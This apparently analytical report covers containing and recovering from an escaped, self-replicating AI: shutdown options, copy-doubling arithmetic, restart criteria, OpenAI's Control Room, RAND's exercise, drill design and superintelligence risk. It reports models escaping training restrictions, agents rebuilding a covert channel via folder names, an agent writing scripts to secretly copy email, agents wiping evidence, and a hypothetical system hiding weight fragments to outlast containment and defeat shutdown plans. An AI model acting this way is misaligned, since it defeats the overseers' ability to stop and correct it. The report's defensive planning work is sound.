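The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be easier for the United States to disrupt. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. The disruption could also hinder responders more than the AI system, because people need the names and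 an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

Disconnecting the internet's physical links would be more thorough, but there are too many to disconnect them all. By one count, more than 1,500 exchange points connect networks to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private networks and connections within countries would still work, so the shutdown would slow the system's communications without ending them.

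The harm to people would be severe in any case, because financial systems, traffic control, emergency services and the controls of many industrial plants depend on the internet. Responders would also have to organise the search for remaining copies without it.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds that the pulse is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres for each weapon, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

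0.1 × 150,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150.

Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more vulnerable because long conductors pick up more energy. The attack could therefore leave many of the AI system's computers intact while destroying the power grid that hospitals and responders rely on. The system might also recover from backups or already have shielded robots.

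Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If responders know which data centres the system is using, they can cut the power there. Otherwise, they would have to damage whole countries in the hope of reaching it.

Vermeer concludes that current tools are unlikely to work reliably. This is convincing for measures that one country improvises alone, but it does not rule out a coordinated response. He argues that governments with arrangements already in place could combine local, regional and national measures, which would do less damage and be more likely to succeed than a single global action.

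### How much time responders would have

A simple calculation shows why advance arrangements matter. **This is an illustration, not a forecast.** Suppose the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, starting from *N*, and responders can no longer contain the system once there are *K* copies. The time available is

*d* × log₂(*K* / *N*) hours.

With *N* = 10, *K* = 10,000 and *d* = 12, the number of copies has to grow a thousandfold. That takes almost ten doublings, or about 120 hours. The next table shows how a fairly quick response might use those five days if the copies keep doubling until the response is complete.

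| Step | Time needed | Hours since the start | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the spread | 48 hours | 48 | 160 |
| Confirm the cause and find the copies | 24 hours | 72 | 640 |
| Decide and give the order | 12 hours | 84 | 1,280 |
| Carry out the order | 24 hours | 108 | 5,120 |

The response succeeds with 12 hours to spare, but only because somebody notices the problem within two days. Hugging Face could have discovered its intrusion in about two days at the earliest, and OpenAI took about nine days to discover its role. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion, twice the whole window.

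Twelve hours for a decision may be optimistic too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Its members had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the options and agree on advice for the president. These steps would come before anyone could carry out an order.

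The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy in a laboratory, against deliberately weak targets. If the number of copies doubled every hour, the window would shrink from 120 hours to 10, and most of the response would have to be automatic. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that some experts doubt the tested models could copy themselves under real conditions. Real networks have more defences, and only a small share of internet servers have chips that can run such models.

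The formula also suggests that slowing the spread would help more than expanding the capacity to respond. If responders doubled the number of copies they could handle, from 10,000 to 20,000, they would gain only one doubling time, or 12 hours. If better security made each doubling take 24 hours, they would gain 120 hours. Deleting copies during the outbreak also helps. If the copies double every 12 hours and responders then delete a quarter of them, the total grows by half each time, and the window lengthens to about 204 hours. To stop the growth, they would have to delete half of all copies every 12 hours.

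This calculation leaves out hidden copies and limits on computing power. If responders had found 10 copies but 40 existed, they would have 24 hours less than they thought. Limited computing power would give them more time. Steady doubling would turn 10 copies into about 2.6 million in nine days, and the system would probably run out of suitable machines long before then.

The limit *K* also depends on where the copies are running and who can shut them down. One operator might stop 10,000 copies in a single data centre with one switch, while 100 copies spread across 60 countries could be too many for any government to stop. Even a few copies can do irreversible harm, so responders might contain the spread in time without preventing that harm.

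### Threat neutralization

A successfully contained AI system can no longer spread or act freely, but it may still exist. Responders therefore have to neutralize the threat before lifting containment, or the danger could return to almost its previous level.

Under the same illustrative numbers, an incomplete clean-up gains little time. Suppose containment stops 10,000 copies and responders delete 99.9 percent of them. Ten remain, and if conditions are otherwise unchanged, the window after reconnection is again 120 hours. If responders delete nine of those ten as well, the last copy needs about 160 hours to reach the limit, which gives them only about 40 more hours.

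Conditions would probably differ somewhat, however. Responders would know what to look for, and network operators would have repaired some of the weaknesses the system had used. A surviving copy might also have learned from the failed attempt. It is hard to say whether the responders or the system would gain more.

OpenAI experienced this on a small scale in July. According to the security company CovertSwarm, OpenAI rebuilt the service that held its agents' messages, and within days the agents were communicating through folder names in a shared storage area. OpenAI had removed the channel without changing the behaviour that created it or blocking every alternative.

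Responders may be able to stop an accidental incident simply by switching off whatever let the agents coordinate. An adversarial system may still be running after it is contained, so it might try to deceive or persuade responders. It could also have prepared for containment. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures. He concedes that a model running this way would be extremely slow, but even a slow copy could look for better hardware. Nobody has observed anything like this scenario.

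Software that an AI system leaves behind is a less dramatic danger. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that one of its agents had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Such scripts do nothing a monitor could notice until they run, so responders have to search stored files as well as running programs.

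### Whether anyone can show that no copy remains

Whether responders can prove that a system is gone depends on where it could have been. If it never left a closed set of machines, they can erase or destroy everything in that set. Gruetzemacher notes that replacing the networks and computers would provide almost complete confidence that the system is gone. Replacing them is practical for one data centre, but hardly for a country.

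Once an AI system has spread across the open internet, it is practically impossible to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of a large model can fit on an ordinary storage drive, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. A copy may also be on an unplugged drive or in a country that refuses inspections.

Inspecting a random sample of computers cannot confirm that every copy of the system is gone unless the sample includes nearly all of them. Suppose the system could be on any of 100 million computers, and inspectors examine 10,000 chosen at random and find nothing. They can then be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 30,000 computers (0.03 percent) hold a copy. To rule out a single remaining copy with the same confidence, they would have to inspect 95 million computers. Even these figures assume that an inspection never misses a copy.

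Agents may also erase their traces. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. A machine with no traces of a copy may therefore still have held one. Records that the system could not reach, such as those kept by a separate network operator, are much better evidence.

A long period without any sign of the system also does not show that every copy is gone. Health authorities could declare smallpox eradicated after a long period without cases because the virus needed to keep infecting people, and nearly all of them showed symptoms. A copy of an AI system can sit on a drive for ten years without spreading or showing any sign that it exists.

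A more realistic standard is to show that no copy can operate on a dangerous scale. Responders can monitor the chips and electricity that a large model needs far more easily than they can search every storage device. If investigators have also traced the known copies, the remaining risk may be low enough to accept. This standard would be inadequate for a system that could do great harm from one ordinary computer.

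### Conditions for restarting

Officials usually can't be certain that it is safe to lift containment, so they need to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough. Otherwise, pressure to restore electricity or payments will determine when they lift it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines a related problem: hidden instructions that lie dormant in many agents until something triggers them. It recommends against assuming that replacing the model ends the incident. An agent also relies on stored memories, startup instructions, add-on programs and shared databases, and any of these could bring the problem back. Responders should rebuild each one from a protected source known to be clean.

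Responders also have to prevent restored machines from synchronising with uncleaned ones. Otherwise, one shared folder could reinfect all of an office's computers the day after they are restored. At least one backup should be offline or under separate administration, because an attacker may target the backups first. Ordinary agents should have no access to the accounts that control the backups.

Gruetzemacher suggests that computers should restart in a "safe mode" with limited functions and stay in it until investigators have verified that the threat is gone. For power stations, he proposes requiring two people to authenticate themselves physically before a restart, so that an AI system with stolen passwords could not reverse a shutdown remotely.

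Reconnecting one region at a time would limit the damage from a mistake. The authorities could watch each region and continue only if nothing suspicious happened. Each pause has to be long enough for a surviving copy to become noticeable. If monitors can detect an outbreak only after it reaches 100 copies, and the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, a single surviving copy would go undetected for about 80 hours, so a one-day pause would give false reassurance. A dormant copy could outlast any pause, so each region would also need a tested way to disconnect again.

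The people who approve the restart should not be the ones who lose money while the service is down. Their criteria should cover at least the following:

- Investigators know how the system spread, and operators have closed that route.
- Every known copy is accounted for, using evidence that the system could not have altered.
- Operators have replaced the passwords and keys it could have obtained.
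- The rebuilt systems come from protected backups and have run in isolation without trouble.
- Someone is on duty with the authority and equipment to disconnect them again.

These conditions cannot all apply to every service. A hospital may need electricity before the investigation is finished. Officials could reconnect the hospital's power but leave its outside network links off, which would give patients most of the benefit with less risk.

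### Restoring power, food, medicine and payments

The same separation suggests an order for restoring power and networks across a whole country. Gruetzemacher points out that the AI system may stay contained if power returns while the networks, including household devices, remain disconnected. If officials had cut the power but left the networks on, they could shut down the networks before restoring power. Electricity could therefore come back first, followed by closed networks for essential services and then the public internet.

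After a complete blackout, engineers begin with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity, then reconnect the grid section by section, keeping supply and demand in balance. Control rooms and field crews have to talk to each other throughout, but mobile phone masts stop working when their batteries run out. A power company that expects to restart without the internet therefore needs its own radio or telephone lines, and enough staff who can operate switches by hand. Gruetzemacher notes that winter gas supplies are a particular weakness in cold countries.

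Shops hold limited stocks of food and order more through computer systems. Gruetzemacher warns that a digital outage lasting only days could badly disrupt supply chains, even if warehouses still had food. Suppliers could prepare a simple fallback, such as repeating the previous week's deliveries until the ordering systems return. Some shops would get too much and others too little, but deliveries would continue. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to begin because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes, though he adds that no government has acted on their findings.

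Medical services should be restored in order of how long patients can safely wait. Someone on a ventilator needs electricity continuously, a dialysis patient may manage for a few days, and many people could wait weeks for a routine prescription. Pharmacies would need printed records or a local database of what each patient takes. Hospital generators provide some time, but they need fuel deliveries, which depend on lorries, roads and payments.

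Payments are the hardest service to restore behind closed networks, because a payment is a message between institutions. Shops could accept cash, or store card payments and send them to the banks later. If 20 million customers could each spend $50 a day through stored card payments for five days, the banks would be exposed to as much as $5 billion in unchecked purchases. Someone, probably the government or the central bank, would have to agree in advance to cover the losses. Otherwise many shops would refuse the cards, and people could go hungry even if the shops had food.

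Gruetzemacher would consider even a fast recovery inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off future choices. During a restart, officials would decide which companies could reconnect first and who could use scarce computing power. A bank or cloud provider that reconnected a month before its competitors might permanently take their customers. Governments could reduce that danger by publishing the order of priority before an emergency and setting an end date for officials' emergency powers.

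## What developers and governments have planned and practised

Restoring a country's services in the right order and stopping a model in the middle of the night are both difficult for people who have never tried. Nuclear regulators therefore require operators to have an emergency plan and then watch them carry it out. AI developers also write emergency plans, but outsiders can see only parts of them. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 and a smaller escape in September led OpenAI to describe in some detail how it now detects and stops misbehaving models.

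### OpenAI's written plans

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice asks them to track, document and report serious incidents. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI published its framework in response to the California law and also cited the EU code, which requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. So those officials may see more than the public does.

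OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under that plan, staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, judge how severe it is and notify "appropriate internal teams". Response teams then contain the incident and look for its cause. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes, may hold a retrospective, and considers whether it has to report the incident outside the company.

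OpenAI's framework does not name anyone who can declare an emergency or order a shutdown. It sets no time limit for stopping a model, makes no arrangements for customers who lose access, gives no conditions for restarting, and does not mention drills. The internal plan may cover all of this, and OpenAI has good reason to keep some details from attackers. But a hospital that relies on one of its models cannot tell from the framework what would happen in an emergency.

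The framework also covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. That would include the July and September escapes, both of which involved models OpenAI was testing or training. But a company needs to know that its emergency plan applies before it has worked out what a model is doing.

OpenAI is clearer about who reviews its decisions on risk. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. This process suits the release of a model, which can wait for a meeting, but an overnight alert needs someone on duty who can act alone.

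OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its safety policy, said that one of the company's teams would "manage safety drills" and that the Safety Advisory Group would maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. Outsiders cannot easily assess the promise of drills unless the company reports when it held them and what went wrong. In early September 2026 OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting even serious real incidents, though it was working on one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

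SB 53 does little to close this gap, because a developer can describe its response process without demonstrating that the process works.

### The September escape and Control Room

In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detection was much faster than in July.

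OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI paused some of the work on its most capable models and resumed training on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

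OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research models, which the company announced in November. Each research job has an identification number. Before the model produces any output, the software that runs it checks with the central system whether that job still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the central system denies permission, so the shutdown does not depend on the model's cooperation. The monitoring system can also order a stop without waiting for a person.

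OpenAI says a job can continue for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop it. A stopped job can run until its permission expires, because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking again for every request. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. OpenAI has applied that rule to all research on its most advanced models and is extending it to other research.

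This is a good design for research, where a false alarm does little harm. It also addresses one problem with a shutdown list, since The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. But Control Room stops the model, and a script that an agent has already started may keep running without it. OpenAI relies on its closed network to contain anything still running.

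The 35 seconds also begin only after staff decide to stop the job or the monitor triggers a stop. That decision was a large part of the problem in September. A 35-second switch would change very little if staff again spent two and a half hours wondering whether to act. OpenAI has since arranged for work to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That rule would have covered the September escape, provided the automatic stop worked.

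Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while hospitals and banks use its public services. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), OpenAI says those services run on a more centralised system, which already has tools for withdrawing models and handling emergencies. The article gives no figure for how long it would take to stop those services.

### What outside assessors will examine

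All these figures come from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

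This work could show whether OpenAI's alarms are reliable, but none of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, includes timing a shutdown or testing whether staff know what to do after an alert.

Apollo's assessors also work under restrictions. They must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restrictions matter for emergency planning because night-shift staff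 are likely to know about weaknesses that nobody has written down.

### Rehearsals inside the companies

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios in which an AI-related event, most likely a cyberattack, cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

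Most of this planning concerns politics. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that the executives are preparing for a public and political revolt after the event, and that the work "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". They expect Democrats to try to restrict AI quickly and want to influence the laws Congress would then consider. The planning also includes testing worst-case scenarios, but the article describes no shutdown drills, warning system or help for people without power.

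*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, a Tom's Hardware article based on the Axios report, compares these sessions with the Pentagon's war games. The comparison makes the sessions sound more operational than they do in the Axios report.

Emergency planning can reasonably include political work, since legislators who understand the technology are less likely to pass a bad law in a hurry. But time spent on that work could also go into agreeing with a power company on how to warn it. OpenAI told Axios that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

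The next table compares OpenAI's published arrangements with the functions that US regulators require of a nuclear emergency plan. The last column covers the work announced for the four outside assessors.

| Nuclear function | Closest AI equivalent | What OpenAI has made public | Announced outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Named people who can declare an emergency and order a stop at any hour | Bodies that review risk decisions; round-the-clock incident response; no named person who declares an emergency | None listed |
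| Classification | Written thresholds based on which barriers have failed | Severity judged under an internal plan; automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet | None listed |
| Notification | Prompt warnings to victims, other developers and governments | A 30-minute target for alerting its own staff; outside reports where the law requires them or OpenAI thinks them advisable | None listed |
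| Assessment | Monitoring that shows what a model is doing and how far it has spread | Several layers of monitoring on its most advanced training runs | Apollo and METR will examine parts of it |
| Protective action | Stopping the model; telling outsiders what to disconnect | A 35-second limit for stopping research jobs after a decision | No timing of shutdowns listed, though Apollo will see records of interventions |
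| Exercises | Practised responses, with correction of faults | Discussion exercises; attempts by its own models to break out of closed environments | None listed |
| Recovery | Conditions for restarting; repair of damage outside the company | Fixes for root causes; a retrospective if needed | None listed |

OpenAI's arrangements are strongest for monitoring and stopping its own models, which it can do alone, and weakest for dealing with people outside the company. The same was true of reactor operators before Three Mile Island, and regulators had to force them to change.

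### The American plan for a "black" cyberattack

If an AI system attacked many organisations at once, the US government would probably first treat it as a cyberattack. The existing framework for responding to one is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes a draft update that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in December 2024. The draft includes six levels of severity, from white (an unconfirmed or insignificant incident) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives).

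Officials can use the black level when a threat is imminent, which is an advantage over the AI scales that require measured losses. But they need to know the likely consequences. An incident in which agents had entered a single company, as at Hugging Face, might be ranked low until someone realised how easily the agents could enter others.

The draft provides for a group to coordinate the federal response to a major incident. The FBI would lead in investigating and countering the threat, CISA would give technical help to the affected organisations, and intelligence officials would gather and analyse information. These duties suit an attack by a criminal or a foreign state. If the attacker were a malfunctioning commercial model, the most useful step might be to phone the developer's duty engineer. None of the roles that Matthews lists includes ordering a developer to stop a model.

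CISA has also prepared guidance for its own staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that the guidance uses terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. A shared vocabulary could save time in a crisis, though officials in an exercise the year before had lacked much more than that.

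### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran its simulated National Security Council meeting about rogue AI agents four times over about two months, with different players each time. As Smith and colleagues explain, a facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

The four groups had 50 places. Current or former officials filled 17, including seven whom RAND classed as government principals, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33. One group had a single official and 11 analysts, while all 11 players in another were current or former officials. RAND invited officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Its list includes nobody from an AI developer or an electricity company.

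In the first half, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

Uncertainty about who or what had caused the attack dominated the discussion. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was an AI system that nobody controlled, they needed China to help lock down networks quickly. A government could hardly prepare to fight China while sharing its network defences with China.

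Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, they questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown of such machines. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect but had none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

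The second half takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, without communicating or revealing any motive. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Two groups also discussed how to guide the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the response.

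RAND collected the capabilities that players wished they had.

| Missing capability | What players wanted it for |
|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial controls, arranged with the companies that make and use them | Stopping infected machines without switching off everything |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Finding out who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate |
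| Options for deterring other states | Preventing a rival from exploiting the crisis |
| Means of counterattacking the agents | Removing them; suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons |
| Secure communications | Coordinating the response if agents had compromised ordinary networks |
| Backup systems for finance, food and health care | Restoring services that could not be repaired quickly |
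| A private channel to China | Organising a joint response to a shared danger |

They also wanted written plans for informing the public, working with other governments, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, and continuing to develop AI for cyberdefence during an attack. Another plan would set rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

The United States has since announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Several of the other capabilities would also help against an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify paying for them even if it thought loss of control very unlikely.

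The exercise is good evidence of what experienced people would ask for, but much weaker evidence of what would work, because players did not have to operate any of the capabilities they requested. The scenario also passes quickly over the period when a response has the best chance. Between the two halves, investigators identify the agents, and by the time the players meet again the agents are everywhere. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. At the illustrative rate of one doubling every 12 hours, the five days available for containment would have ended two days before that second meeting.

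RAND plans further runs in which players may have better tools for tracing an attack or receive draft plans to criticise. A run that began 20 hours after the first escape and included a developer's duty engineer and a network operator would be equally useful.

### Discussing a response and performing one

Emergency planners distinguish between exercises in which people discuss what they would do and exercises in which they do it. RAND's exercise and those that OpenAI described to Axios were discussion exercises, often called tabletops. In a functional drill, staff perform part of the response to a simulated emergency, using their real equipment and authority. A graded drill also has a standard set beforehand and an observer who decides whether the staff met it.

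Tabletop exercises are cheap to run and good at exposing disagreements. RAND's players learned in two hours that they could not choose a response without knowing who had attacked, which would have been harder to discover through a drill.

A tabletop exercise can go well because everyone shares a false belief. If OpenAI's staff had discussed a scenario like the September escape a month before it happened, somebody would probably have said that the run would stop automatically, and the discussion would have moved on. A functional drill would have shown that the run kept going and that staff did not know what to do next. The second problem is harder to fix than a software setting.

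OpenAI already tests some of its defences. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The company also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, according to Business Today. These tests check the barriers and the alarm, but a drill would have to start with a person looking at an alert and deciding whether to believe it.

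### A drill that would count

An outside examiner would choose the date and time of the drill. Only the few people in the company needed to prevent an accident would know about it, and none of them would be on the response team. The examiner would then start a harmless job in the developer's research system that behaves like an escaping agent, for example by contacting the examiner's decoy server. A scripted program would be safer than a real misbehaving model and give the responders the same signals.

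The examiner would also take away a person or system that staff normally rely on. The usual head of the response team might be unreachable, or the company's messaging service might be down. In another drill, the main shutdown system could appear to fail, so staff would have to use the backup. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that businesses should be asking how they would make phone calls or continue operating with no service at all, which a drill would test.

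The clock would record each of the following points.

| Point | Evidence the examiner would use |
|---|---|
| The job first breaks a rule | The decoy server's own log |
| The alarm sounds | The alert, compared with the examiner's clock |
| A person begins to review it | The responder's first recorded action |
| Someone decides to stop the job | The order and the name of the person who gave it |
| The job stops | The last contact with the decoy server |
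| The company confirms that no copy is running | Records that the job could not have altered, such as power use or a separate network log |
| An outside contact receives a warning | A test message to a government duty officer or another developer |

The main result should be the time from the alarm to the confirmed stop, because it includes delays from both the equipment and human hesitation. OpenAI's own rules allow staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alert and Control Room at most another 35 seconds. This suggests that a research job should stop within about 31 minutes of the alarm, plus the time needed to confirm that no copy is left, a limit the September run would have missed by about two hours.

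Some drills should use an alert with a harmless cause that staff can find if they investigate. Otherwise a team could score perfectly by always stopping everything, which would be a bad habit in a service that hospitals use.

After each drill, the examiner would list the faults, set a deadline for correcting them, perhaps 30 days for a serious one, and then repeat the part the developer failed. Regulators can similarly require a remedial exercise at a nuclear plant. To give the drill force, a developer that failed again could lose permission to run agents on its most capable models until it passed.

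Passing a single drill would prove very little. Suppose each drill has the same unknown chance of failure, *p*, and the results are independent. A company then passes *n* drills in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After four straight passes, it could rule out only failure rates above about 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Twelve passes would lower that limit to about 22 percent, and 59 would lower it to 5 percent.

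A developer could test the switch thoroughly within two months by stopping a randomly chosen research job every day. It could keep the larger drills to test the staff, since it is unlikely to hold 59 full drills a year. Quarterly drills with different scenarios would still be far more frequent than the nuclear industry's full exercises, which take place every two years. Research systems change much faster than reactors, so a two-year-old result might describe equipment that no longer exists.

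Larger exercises would have to include outsiders. The UK's proposed new clause 12 would have required data centres to practise receiving and carrying out a shutdown order, and a joint exercise could test the developer, the data centre and the official issuing the order together. The customers who depend most on the developer could test their fallbacks at the same time.

### Cost, secrecy and disruption

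A drill would cost little compared with what developers already spend on monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. If a training run used 50,000 chips at $3 an hour each, that overhead would cost $30,000 an hour. Stopping the whole run for a two-hour drill would waste about $300,000, as much as ten hours of monitoring. Most drills would cost less because they would stop only one small job. Staff time and the examiner's fee would add to the bill, which might matter to a small company but would hardly matter to one that trains the most capable models.

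Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A published account of a failed drill could reveal to an attacker which alarm is slow, or become part of the training data for a later model. It could also be used in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face intrusion among 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A company in that position may prefer not to record its failures in writing.

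The examiner could publish the date, the times and whether the company passed, and give the technical details only to the company and a regulator. The law could also bar penalties for faults found in a drill if the company corrects them by the deadline, while leaving it liable for real harm. Withholding the technical details would lose some public scrutiny, but customers and neighbouring companies would still have much more information than they have now, which is only the developer's own account of a 35-second switch.

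The examiner would need more freedom than OpenAI's current assessors have, because a drill cannot be unannounced if the examiner has to consult the company before speaking to the night shift.

A drill's disruption depends on what it stops. Internal research is the least disruptive place to begin, and the escapes of 2026 started there. For a public service, the developer could practise on a separate copy that handles no real customers, and run the full shutdown only at a time it has announced to customers. An announced shutdown would still test whether the fallback works, though not how people respond without warning.

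An unannounced drill can also coincide with a real emergency, and staff who have been through several drills may assume that the next alert is another test. The few people who know about the drill therefore need an agreed phrase, verified on a separate line, that ends it at once. Responders should otherwise treat every alert as real, even if they suspect a drill, because they still get practice at stopping the job quickly.

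## Whether recovery planning means anything for a superintelligence

A scripted program can stand in for an escaping agent in a drill, but it behaves the same way whatever the responders do. A superintelligence could read the emergency plan, work out how to defeat it and wait until it could do so. If so, arrangements for stopping and containing weaker AI systems would be useless in the gravest case, and people would do better to concentrate on preventing that case or on not building such a system.

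### The argument that there is no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a more pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online *Book Review* adds two conditions that their title leaves out. They mean that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques.

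Developers cannot choose exactly which goals a model acquires in training, so a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with people's. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. The system could therefore have reason to take power from people who might switch it off, even if it was not hostile to them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers such incentives plausible for agents that are much more intelligent than people and have problematic objectives.

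A system with those goals would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, because its developers would retrain it or shut it down if they noticed anything wrong. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops cooperating. Until then, it would pass the developers' tests, as a safe system would, so passing them would be weak evidence of safety.

The system would also anticipate the emergency plan. Many people have to know a plan for it to work, and they could hardly keep it secret from a system that can break into their computers. The system might disable the shutdown controls or hide copies of itself before doing anything suspicious. Planners therefore can't assume, as nuclear planners can, that the hazard does not react to the plan.

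Finally, the system would wait until it could take over even if people resisted, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then correct the mistake and try again. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) calls this the "first critical try". He thinks human science might solve the problem with 100 years and unlimited attempts, but he objects that people will have to succeed the first time.

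Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. No technician could reach the lander, but the engineers had foreseen that they might need to make repairs and could send it new software. In 1982, when its battery was wearing out, they sent an update intended to help. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. This cut off the engineers' only means of repair, and they never regained contact.

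| Premise | Kind | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's goals conflict with people's and give it reason to seek power | Motive | Training that reliably produces acceptable goals |
| It hides those goals until resistance would fail | Motive and capability | Impatience, mistakes, or monitoring that exposes its reasoning |
| It anticipates the emergency plan and disables it | Capability | Steps that it cannot discover or cannot reach |
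| It can gain a decisive advantage | Capability | Physical limits, or a society that is hard to take over |
| It does so before people can organise | Speed | Slow or visible growth in its power |

An AI system that became powerful overnight would hardly need to hide, but slower progress in AI would not be enough to make people safe. A system that hid well could spend years preparing, so people would also need some way to notice what it was preparing.

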